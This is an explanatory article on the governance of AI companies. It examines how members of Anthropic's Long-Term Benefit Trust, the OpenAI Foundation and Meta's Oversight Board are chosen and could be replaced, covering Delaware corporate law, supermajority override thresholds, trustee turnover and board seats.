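# Who appoints and who can replace the overseers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

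## What are the three bodies, and what would it take to replace their members?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are American companies that build artificial intelligence. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Meta develops its own models alongside older products such as Facebook and Instagram. Each company has set up a body to hold it to something other than profit. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The overseers are Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation's directors, and the members and trustees of the Oversight Board.

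Overseers cannot easily refuse a company that can dismiss them at will. Shareholders, founders or managers who want a compliant body do not need to abolish it if they have a path to replacement, meaning any way for people outside the body to change its members or end its powers without its consent. The simplest is an override, a rule that lets specified shareholders change or end the body's powers over its objection.

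### The three bodies

Anthropic wrote an early version of its trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first investment documents in 2021. The trust took its present form in 2023, when the company created a special class of stock for it. Anthropic explained at the time that AI could cause very great harm to people who have no contract with the company, from national security risks to economic disruption, while company law makes directors answer to shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally elects and removes the "Class T" directors, who make up a majority of the board. Its stock gives it no vote on the matters that shareholders generally decide and no claim on the company's money. The trustees do not decide whether to release a model, and in 2023 Anthropic expected them to stay out of day-to-day decisions and ordinary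 commercial strategy.

Anthropic's rules exist in two versions, and most published explanations of how the trust works date from 2023 and describe the older one. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November 2026 that it had closed its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. The listing introduced new classes of stock, including a single share that gives the co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

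OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit business in 2019. On 28 October 2025, its board chair, Bret Taylor, announced a reorganisation that left the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business, now OpenAI Group PBC (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Taylor put the Foundation's stake in the company at about $130 billion and its first charitable commitment at $25 billion, for health research and protection against the risks of AI. The Foundation does not run the company day to day, because Delaware law ordinarily gives that job to the company's own board, however powerful its main shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent nearly a year in talks with OpenAI before the reorganisation,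 which went ahead subject to conditions.

Meta, then called Facebook, set up the Oversight Board in 2019 and 2020 so that some disputed decisions about posts would be made outside the company. The Board rules on content moderation and, according to its *How we are governed*, gives priority to cases that could affect many users, are critical to public discourse or raise important questions about Meta's policies. It has no say over how Meta trains, tests or releases AI models, but it belongs in this comparison because of its design. A trust stands between Meta and the Board, and the trust owns a separate company that employs the Board's support staff. Meta therefore does not employ those staff, although it created and funded the trust.

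### The legal forms

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose law provides most of the legal forms relevant here. A corporation's board of directors is the small group with final authority over it. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's founding document provides otherwise. The board appoints and supervises the chief executive, who hires the staff. Shareholders ordinarily elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them. Anthropic observed in 2023 that only shareholders have these rights, so the usual ways of holding directors to account all push them towards shareholders' financial interests.

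The founding document is the certificate of incorporation, often called the charter. A company files it with the state, and the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter requires it to list the classes of stock. It also fixes the powers of each class. Bylaws are operating rules that rank below the certificate. Either document can set the number of directors. Whoever can change the bylaws can add seats, unless the certificate fixes the number, in which case the certificate must be amended. Adding seats matters because a right to elect three directors gives a majority on a board of five but a minority on a board of seven. In its description of the Class T directors, Anthropic guards against this by defining them as a majority of the authorised board rather than a fixed number.

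A certificate can also make a rule depend on something outside the document, such as an event or another body's decision, if it clearly states how the rule will then operate. A class of stock may therefore gain or lose power on a certain date or after a certain vote, without an amendment. Anyone looking for a way to replace members has to check for such triggers as well as the amendment procedure.

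A company can issue classes of stock with different rights. Its certificate of incorporation may give one class many votes and another none, and may let a class elect particular directors. It may also give those directors more or less than one vote each at board meetings, so a count of seats does not always measure power. The class letters have no fixed meaning across companies. Anthropic's Class N stock, held mainly by strategic business partners, has no vote except where the law requires one, while OpenAI's Class N stock gives the Foundation its control.

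Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines this form as a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

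The form gives directors considerable freedom. A decision about the balance satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to members of the public because of the public benefit, and only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over the balance. A recent ruling widened this freedom. Once the directors of an ordinary company decide to sell control, Delaware courts examine whether they sought the best price, under the *Revlon* doctrine. The law firm Cooley's *Court holds Revlon duties don't apply to PBC* (2026) reports that on 29 July 2026 Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook declined to apply that standard to the directors of a public benefit corporation, because the statute requires them to weigh other interests too. It was the first decision on the point.

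Directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of revenue, or the reverse, with little legal risk either way. The company's behavior therefore depends heavily on who the directors are. Anthropic said it added a trust because the corporate form permitted directors to consider the public but gave them no incentive to do so.

In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as a document called the trust agreement directs. The settlor creates and funds the trust; Meta is the settlor of the Oversight Board's trust. Most trusts serve named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries and serves a stated purpose instead. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) makes such a trust valid and allows a person appointed under its terms to enforce it. The Delaware General Assembly has since reworded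 the section but kept the rule that a trust for a declared purpose is valid. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, and its purpose mirrors the company's.

A nonprofit corporation has no owners to whom it can pay profits. In Delaware it is usually a nonstock corporation, which has members instead of shareholders. If neither the certificate nor the bylaws identify the members, the people entitled to vote for the governing body count as members. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, a majority of all the governing body's members can amend the certificate, unless it reserves a vote for someone else. A nonprofit that oversees a company thus has no shareholders who could vote its directors out or stop them from loosening the rules that bind them.

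### Two default rules that protect a special class of stock

Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation both exercise power through special stock. Delaware law protects such stock in two ways, even where the company's own documents don't mention those protections.

The first protection limits amendments to the certificate. A stock corporation ordinarily needs a board resolution that proposes the change and declares it advisable, and then the votes of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote. If the change would "alter or change the powers, preferences, or special rights" of a class so as to harm it, the Delaware Code also requires a separate vote of that class, whether or not the certificate grants one. A trust that holds all the shares of its class can therefore block such an amendment even if every other shareholder votes for it. If a certificate requires a supermajority (more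 than a simple majority) for some action, only the same supermajority can remove that requirement.

The protection is narrower than its wording might suggest. In 2022 Fox Corporation and Snap Inc. amended their certificates to shield their officers from certain claims for damages. Holders of non-voting shares objected that they had lost a power to sue and were owed a separate class vote. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim in an opinion by Chief Justice Seitz (2024). According to Justia's summary of *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*, the right to sue belonged to shareholders in general, and the separate vote protects only powers that the certificate gives to a class as a class. The vote therefore protects a right to elect certain directors if the certificate gives that right to one class alone, but it doesn't protect rights that the overseers share with every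 other shareholder.

The second protection limits who can remove a director. Normally the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote for directors can remove one with or without cause, "cause" meaning roughly misconduct or unfitness. But where the certificate lets one class of shares elect a director, the Delaware Code lets only that class vote on removing the director without cause. Otherwise, the other shareholders could dismiss a trust's director right after the trust elected them. The exception covers only removal without cause, so the general rule seems to still apply to removal for cause.

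Both protections belong to whoever holds the special stock. They don't help a trustee who loses that position, because corporate law leaves the choice of trustees to the trust agreement.

### Five questions for each body

A path to replacement can run through any of several documents, so the same five questions apply to each body.

1. Who picks the members? Under Anthropic's 2023 rules the company chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors.
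2. Who can remove them? A short term of office counts here, since a body or person that declines to renew a member has removed that member without having to give a reason. Anthropic's 2023 rules set terms of one year.
3. Who can amend the rules? The certificate, the bylaws and the trust agreement each have their own procedure, and a strict one gives little protection if a looser one leads to the same result.
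4. Who pays? Meta is the settlor of the Oversight Board's trust. The OpenAI Foundation has wealth of its own, but that wealth consists largely of shares in the company it oversees, and Taylor himself noted that the stake gains value as the company succeeds. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company but depend on it for information and resources, which it may withhold on certain grounds.
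5. Who can sue? A rule that nobody can take to court binds only those who wish to keep it, and a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to bring a case.

### Why appointment and amendment belong together

Companies tend to answer the first question most prominently, but that answer alone can mislead. Suppose an invented company, Northlake, has five directors. A trust with three trustees holds a special share that elects three of the five. The trustees choose their own successors, and nobody outside the trust can dismiss them. From the appointment rules alone, it would seem that outsiders cannot replace Northlake's overseers.

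The trust agreement could also let holders of 80% of the ordinary shares amend it without the trustees' consent. Northlake's founders own 45% of those shares, an investment fund owns 25%, employees own 12% and the public owns 18%. If the three directors chosen by the trustees delayed a profitable product, the founders, the fund and the employees, who together hold 82%, could amend the agreement so that a simple majority of ordinary shares appoints the trustees. The founders and the fund, with 70%, could then appoint three new trustees, who could use the special share to replace the three directors with others willing to release the product.

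Neither of Delaware's protections would have helped the old trustees. Nobody amended Northlake's certificate, so the special class had no amendment to vote on. The removal rule, applied as written, benefited the new trustees, who by then controlled the share.

With a threshold of 85%, the same coalition falls three points short and needs votes from the public shareholders. If the threshold stays at 80% but the fund sells its whole stake to the public, the founders and employees are left with 57% and need another 23 points. The strength of an override depends on who owns the shares as well as on the threshold, so any large sale can change it. Strict limits on amendment don't help if the founders appoint the trustees, because the founders can wait for terms to expire and choose replacements.

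Northlake's clause resembles a real one in Anthropic's 2023 rules. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted Anthropic's trust, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a "failsafe" that allowed a supermajority of stockholders to amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the listing documents as leaving a similar power with the founders and employees together.

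## Who chooses Anthropic's trustees, and which directors do the trustees choose?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exercise their power through the directors they elect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anyone who wanted a more compliant trust could therefore try to influence the choice of trustees or directors, and different rules govern each choice.

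### How a person becomes a trustee

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a search that Anthropic said took a year. All five worked outside Anthropic. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah led health and development charities. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as their makers intend. Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity linked to the effective altruism movement. Shah became chair and still held that post in October 2026.

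The board chose trustees only that once. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect later ones in consultation with Anthropic. The company can comment on candidates but has no vote under the 2023 rules. News reports often leave this unclear. When the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, wrote that Anthropic had named him. Anthropic announced the appointment, but the 2023 rules gave the decision to the trustees.

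Trustees can easily remove each other because their terms last only one year. If a simple majority decides, three of five trustees can drop a colleague within a year by not re-electing that person. When only three trustees are in office, two can do this.

Anthropic's 2023 account mentions no way for the company or its shareholders to dismiss a trustee mid-term, apart from the "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the whole arrangement. Any more detailed rule on removal would be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic kept private for three years. During that time, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, argued that the agreement could easily leave the trust without practical power, even if nobody had intended that. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German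 version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's provisions as undisclosed. Anthropic filed the agreement with its listing documents four days later, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Earlier descriptions of the trust, including most of the criticism, come from people who had not seen the agreement.

### Money and conflicts of interest

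Anthropic describes its trustees as independent of its managers and investors. They hold no equity in the company, so they earn nothing when its share price rises, unlike ordinary directors, who are often paid in stock.

These rules cover what trustees own while they serve, but they did not prevent one from taking a job at the company. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reports. He had been a trustee for about seven months. Nothing in the public record suggests that he was lenient with the company during that time. But even a trustee who is barred from owning shares has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's managers if he or she hopes for a senior post there.

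Two trustees left earlier because of outside work. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to test advanced models.

### The trustees since 2023

| Trustee | Position on joining | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | In office, October 2026 |
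| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action | 2023 | By July 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | 2023 | By July 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | In office, October 2026 |
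| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | In office, October 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | In office, October 2026 |

The end dates for Bahl and Robinson are based on Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which listed Bernanke's fellow trustees as Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar when he joined. Bahl and Robinson had therefore left by then.

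The trust has often had fewer than five trustees. Matheny's seat was empty for about eighteen months, until Fontaine joined in June 2025. The trust had three trustees for the last fourteen of those months, after Christiano left in April 2024, and it chose a director during that time. It had four trustees again in July 2026, three after Cuéllar left in August, and four after Stubbs joined on 21 October. The prospectus for the listing still describes a trust with five trustees.

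Vacancies matter because the trustees choose their own successors. When the trust is small, very few people choose the trustees and directors, and a single resignation can change the majority. Each vacancy also gives the company's managers another chance to be consulted about the next trustee.

When Christiano left, the trust lost its only original member whose main work was technical AI safety. The four trustees in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz concludes from the listing documents that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That may be sensible, since the trustees mainly pick directors, but trustees without expertise in technical safety must rely on others to judge whether a technical warning is serious.

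### From one director to a majority

Morley and colleagues describe a schedule under which the trust would first elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. It said it chose a gradual start because a young company works better with few people to satisfy, and because this would leave room to correct an experimental design.

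The first right arose in 2023, but the trustees did not use it until May 2024, when they appointed Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the software company Confluent. A year later they added Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) quotes Shah citing Hastings's leadership experience, his philanthropy and his interest in the social problems AI raises. Hastings had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity.

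By then the trustees could already have chosen a majority of the directors. *The Time article is materially wrong about a bunch of stuff*, a comment from 2025, estimated that they had held this power for almost a year without using it, which would mean they gained it around the second half of 2024. The comment called both the earlier delay in appointing a first director and the long period with three trustees "somewhat concerning".

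Two possible reasons at most partly explain the gap of more than a year. The trustees may have wanted to search carefully, since a poor director could do more harm than an empty seat, but a careful search takes a few months. They may also have been content with the board as it was. Until the trustees acted, the directors whom founders and investors had elected kept their majority. After Hastings arrived, three of them served alongside two trust appointees.

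Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, joined the board in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement did not say who had appointed him. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) infers that the trust did, because the other directors account for all the seats that shareholders fill. Anthropic did say that the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When he joined in April 2026, the trust had a majority, with four directors on a board that had grown to seven. The majority lasted until May, when Kreps resigned. loops presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest.

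| Date | Change | Directors chosen by the trust | Other directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Kreps joins | 1 | 3 |
| May 2025 | Hastings joins | 2 | 3 |
| February 2026 | Liddell joins | 3 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 4 | 3 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 3 | 3 |

On 7 October 2026, 19 days before Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus, Kreps's seat was still empty. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan held the trust's other three seats. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Holders of preferred stock, which investors in private companies usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi to a seat that Anthropic created for them in 2023.

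According to loops, the certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. So if the six directors had split according to who elected them, Dario Amodei's side would have won. The trustees could have ended this advantage at any time by filling the vacancy.

Before the listing, a separate voting agreement might have bound the trust to appoint directors in certain ways, as loops notes. The certificate referred to this agreement, but it was not public. The trust also had weaker power over decisions outside the boardroom than some reports suggest. Anthropic's 2023 account describes a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to their directors or replace them, but it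 does not stop the transaction, although Bilanz says that the trust can block important decisions.

### The board after the listing

The listing kept the board at seven seats but changed how shareholders fill them. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives the fullest description. The trust elects three directors outright. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders' special share gives them 50.1% of that vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal.

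This description calls for some caution because Head Topics produced it with AI assistance from a CTV News story, and it rounds the founders' share to 51%. Anthropic confirms the outline on the cover of its prospectus. The trust "generally" elects and removes the Class T directors, who are a majority of the board, or four of its seven members. The cover does not give a special rule for one of them, though "generally" leaves room for an exception. Mowshowitz, who read the full filing, also writes that one of the Class T seats is "trickier" than the rest. The three accounts are consistent if the seventh director counts as a Class T director whom the trust cannot choose alone, but the consent rule itself still rests on the press account.

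If that account is right, four of the seven board seats belong to the class the trust elects, but saying that the trust elects four directors overstates its power. The trust controls only three seats without needing anyone's permission, one short of a majority.

Investors also appear to have lost to the general vote their right to fill the board seat that Anthropic created in 2023 to represent them. The cover of the prospectus describes no class of stock for the preferred shareholders who elected Razavi, and the founders' share carries a vote on every director outside Class T.

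Between May and the listing, the trustees could apparently have chosen Kreps's successor without anyone's consent. If they left the seat open until the new rules took effect, the next appointment needed the committee's approval, and they would in effect have let a right lapse that they had waited years to receive.

### The nominating committee

A nominating committee proposes candidates for a company's board. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to fill this role, so that managers cannot pick the people who supervise them. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it qualifies for this exemption.

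Anthropic has used the exemption. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. She is a co-founder, the company's president and the chair of its board, so she could not serve there as an independent director. Head Topics reports the founders are expected to control the committee. Among the directors chosen by the trust, Hastings is the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell sit on the safety committee.

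A Delaware board ordinarily chooses the members of its own committees by majority vote. The committee must approve the seventh director, who may then cast the deciding vote on who sits on the committee. A seventh director who sided with the trust could help replace the founders' members on the committee, and the trust could then fill the seventh seat with whomever it chose. Anthropic could prevent this by fixing the committee's membership in its certificate or in an agreement with the founders. The founders would need a provision like this to keep a lasting majority on the committee.

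### A board split three against three

The rules for electing directors matter most when the three directors whom only the trust elects disagree with the three whom other shareholders elect. Suppose the trust's three want to postpone a new model on safety grounds, and the other three want to release it. Real directors may not divide this way. They owe their duties to the company, whoever elected them, and Hastings might well agree with Dario Amodei.

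When all seven seats are filled, the seventh director has the deciding vote. If that director votes for release, the trust cannot dismiss them unless the nominating committee agrees. If the director votes against release, the committee cannot dismiss them either, because the reported rule lets it refuse consent but not act alone. Waiting for the term to end may not help, because Delaware's default rule keeps a director in office until a successor takes over. A dispute over the successor would therefore leave the current director in place. This gives both sides good reason to be demanding about the first appointment.

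The committee can reject every candidate the trust proposes for the seventh seat, leaving the seat empty and the six directors tied three to three. Delaware law ordinarily requires a majority of the directors present, so a tied motion fails. In this example the managers can release the model unless the board stops them, so the release goes ahead. But the trust's three directors can block steps that need the board's approval, such as a merger or an issue of new shares, by voting no.

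The chief executive's tie-breaking vote would remove that protection. If Anthropic kept the October rule in its new certificate, Dario Amodei could break almost any tie, and the committee could keep the trust's directors in the minority by leaving the seat vacant. If the company dropped the rule at the listing, a vacancy would let each side block the other.

Under the October rule, Amodei would presumably have a conflict of interest on a motion to dismiss him and lose the power to break a tie. If he could still cast his ordinary vote as a director, the motion would fail three to three. If he could not vote at all, the trust's directors would win three to two. On a full board, the trust's directors would need the seventh director's support in either case, and that director would hold the seat with the consent of a committee that includes Amodei's sister.

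## Who could overrule Anthropic's trust before the company was listed?

Trustees who pick their own successors are secure only while the trust stays unchanged. From 2023, Anthropic's shareholders could change the trust, and a large enough majority could do so without the trustees' agreement. The terms of this override were in the certificate of incorporation, which anyone could order from the state of Delaware, and the trust agreement, which Anthropic kept private until October 2026.

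### Three ways to change the trust

In October 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to materially change the trust or its rights. The trustees could agree on the change with the shareholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, with the company's directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also make the change alone.

The lawyers do not explain why the directors' role expired, but it was probably because the trustees would eventually choose most of the directors. The trustees could then have enlarged their own powers by making a deal with a board made up mostly of people they could dismiss.

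Only the supermajority vote could override the trustees, because the other two procedures needed their consent. The lawyers explained that the required majority would rise over time because experience would accumulate and the need for commitment would grow as the technology became more powerful. In 2023 nobody had run a trust like this one, so an easy way to correct it was worth having. Later the company's models would be more dangerous and far more profitable, so shareholders would have the strongest motive to remove cautious trustees when caution mattered most. A fixed threshold would therefore have offered less and less protection.

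### The thresholds in the certificate

Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the figures in their public accounts. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a mid-2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes the relevant definition in full from a copy of the certificate that its writer obtained. Shareholders could meet the threshold either by reaching a percentage of all the votes together or by winning separate votes in three groups: the founders, the holders of Series A preferred stock (from an early funding round), and the holders of other preferred stock with votes. Both routes became harder one year after the "Final Phase-In Date", the date on which the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

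| Vote required | Until one year after the phase-in date | From then on |
|---|---|---|
| Either: all voting shares together | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| Or all three of: founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |

The combined percentage leaves out non-voting preferred stock and the Class T stock, so the trust could not use its own votes to avoid being overruled.

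In the early period, a bare majority in each of the three groups was enough to override the trust, although Anthropic had told the public that an override needed "sufficiently large supermajorities" of shareholders. If the seven co-founders held equal stakes, four of them could have carried the founders' vote. After the increase, it would have taken six. The Series A requirement did not rise. Read literally, it fell slightly, from more than half to exactly half.

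According to the same post, changing the certificate's Class T provisions also required the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a five-member board that meant four directors, so three trust appointees were more than enough to block a change. If the rule counted only sitting directors, the three whom the trust had not chosen could have met the threshold on their own between May 2024 and May 2025, when empty seats meant they made up exactly 75% of the board. On the seven-member board of April 2026, six directors had to agree, so any two could block a change.

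### When the higher threshold began to apply

Published accounts disagree on the dates. The AI Lab Watch post puts the phase-in date in November 2024, so the 85% threshold would have taken effect in November 2025. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a working paper by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), says the trust was to gain its majority in May 2027 or when the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

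A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the definition of the phase-in date, which explains most of the difference. The date was 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Fried and Reiter leave out the eight months. If the phase-in date was November 2024, the board would have made that determination around March of that year.

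On these dates, the stricter threshold applied for the whole year before the listing. If Anthropic had raised money more slowly, the weaker threshold could have lasted until May 2028.

### What each document controlled

The certificate sets how many directors the holder of the Class T stock elects, when the company must notify that holder, and how the stock could become ordinary stock. The trust agreement governs the trustees who hold the stock.

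Shareholders could not change the certificate by themselves, because of Delaware's default rules on amendments and the 75% board vote that Anthropic had added. Fried and Reiter report that the certificate also required the trust's consent to change the size of the board, except for an increase in which the trust elected at least half of the new directors. The AI Lab Watch post reads one clause as forbidding Anthropic to take away the Class T stockholder's powers for as long as that stock existed, but says this is probably a misreading.

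Any power of shareholders alone to overrule the trust must therefore have come from the trust agreement. loops reached the same conclusion from the certificate as Anthropic amended it in September 2026. That version has no provision that lets other shareholders overrule the trust. It does allow the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes.

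As the Northlake example showed, a strict certificate did not protect against this, because shareholders could have replaced the trustees without changing the Class T share.

Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust agreement, the certificate and the main contracts between the trust and the company shared one set of amendment procedures. That suggests the 75% and 85% figures applied to all of them, though it is hard to reconcile with the certificate, which also requires a board vote. In May 2026, almost two years after the AI Lab Watch post quoted the certificate's figures, Fried and Reiter still wrote that Anthropic had not revealed the supermajority. Without seeing the trust agreement, outsiders could not confirm that those figures governed the trustees too.

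### A brake inside the boardroom

Investors could also resist the trust's directors without changing the trust itself. Under the certificate that Fried and Reiter examined, some board decisions could require the consent of either the director elected by preferred shareholders or 61% of the directors in office. A bare majority chosen by the trust fell short of that threshold on a board of five, where three directors make 60%, and on a board of seven, where four make 57%.

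A private agreement with investors listed the decisions this rule covered, so outsiders could not tell whether they included dismissing the chief executive. The rule could not be used to remove a trustee, but it could have made the trust's majority much less useful. By September 2026 the rule was no longer in the certificate, according to loops, although the private agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

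Fried and Reiter also differ from loops about who held the trust's seats. Both put the number of trust-appointed directors at four, but Fried and Reiter count Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, among the four in April 2026 and treat Liddell as a choice of the ordinary shareholders.

### Who could have blocked an 85% vote?

A vote that requires 85% approval fails if holders of more than 15% of the votes withhold their support. The certificate counts all outstanding voting shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

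The seven co-founders were the most likely group to block. Fried and Reiter cite a press estimate from February 2026 that valued each founder's stake at $7 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. Each founder would then have held about 1.8%, and all seven together 12.9%, which is slightly too little to block if every share carried a vote.

Many shares carried no votes. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, said in 2024 that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares. Series B stock, much of which the defunct cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought, also had no votes. If a quarter of the equity had no vote and each of the founders' shares had one, the founders' 12.9% of the equity would give them 17.2% of the votes, and nobody could reach 85% without at least one of them. The founders would hold a blocking stake as long as at least about 14% of the equity had no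 vote, which seems likely given how much Amazon and Google had invested.

In this example, if one founder defects, the other six hold 14.7%, and the override passes if every other shareholder votes for it. Such a turnout is improbable. If holders of 5% of the votes don't vote, opponents need only a little over 10%, which five founders together hold.

Investors could not have used the separate group votes to get around the founders either. If the seven founders held equal stakes, two dissenters would have held the founders' vote to 71%, below the required 75%. The founders could not have overruled the trust alone, because they also needed most of the outside investors. The investors needed the founders' support as long as the founders stayed united and held more than 15% of the votes.

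The headline of Gioino's (2026) *Fortune* article about the Harvard paper, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, implies that outside investors have more power than this arithmetic supports. Fried and Reiter are more careful in the paper, noting that founders willing to give up some profit could make an override harder, or even impossible, depending on the threshold.

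Outsiders could not make the same calculation for other large investors, because only some Series C shares had votes and the public record does not show which investors held them. The trustees might also have had little warning of a shift in voting power. The AI Lab Watch post reports that, from July 2024, Anthropic had to give the trust five days' notice before a transfer of shares with at least 50% of the votes. A sale of 16% could create or break up a blocking stake without triggering that requirement. Its writer would have preferred a 2% threshold, but admitted not knowing how much that would burden the company.

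### The charge that the trust might be powerless

The 2024 LessWrong post that called the trust possibly powerless criticized Anthropic for citing the trust as evidence that it would put safety first, while withholding the terms that would show whether the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. This claim is narrower than the post's title suggests, and the post did not argue that trustees should be free of all control. The threat of a shareholder vote might be enough to restrain the trustees, even if no vote was ever held.

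The post also argued that Anthropic's secrecy suggested the percentages looked bad, since the company could easily have published them. This is weak evidence, because private companies rarely publish their agreements with investors. But Anthropic, unlike most private companies, offered its agreement to the public as a reason for trust, and people outside the company could not check it.

Later disclosures answered some of the doubts:

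- The critic feared that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could easily assemble a supermajority. Israel's statement that neither held voting shares removed the most obvious version of that fear.
- The certificate showed that the early threshold was lower than Anthropic's talk of supermajorities implied, and that the later one was high.
- A clause letting the company and some shareholders enforce the trust agreement had looked like a back door. The author of the AI Lab Watch post later reported being told that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules, but had not verified this.

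The AI Lab Watch writer found no major problem in the certificate and called this a "small positive update". The writer later tentatively described the threshold as very reasonable, but was not a lawyer and warned that they could have missed a well-hidden loophole. The question of who could overrule the trust stayed open for two more years because the override worked through the trust agreement.

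So the charge was a fair complaint about disclosure. But if the trust agreement used the certificate's figures, dismissing the trustees after November 2025 took either 85% of the votes or the support of most founders and most investors, so the charge was too strong as a description of the trust's power in that period. It fits the earlier period better, because a majority of the founders and two majorities of investors might have been enough then, and for much of that time the trust had chosen only one director.

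### The case for an override

The trustees can drop a colleague, but that does not help if most of them are wrong. Morley and colleagues defended the shareholders' power to overrule the trust as a failsafe for this situation. They also called the trust an experiment, and a company takes a large risk if it starts an experiment that it cannot end after it fails.

Fried and Reiter develop the argument furthest. Critics of bodies like the trust usually worry that overseers will do too little, because investors, founders and employees with shares push for profit. Fried and Reiter add that overseers may also do too much, harming investors and setting back their own mission, because nobody can design incentives around a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity.

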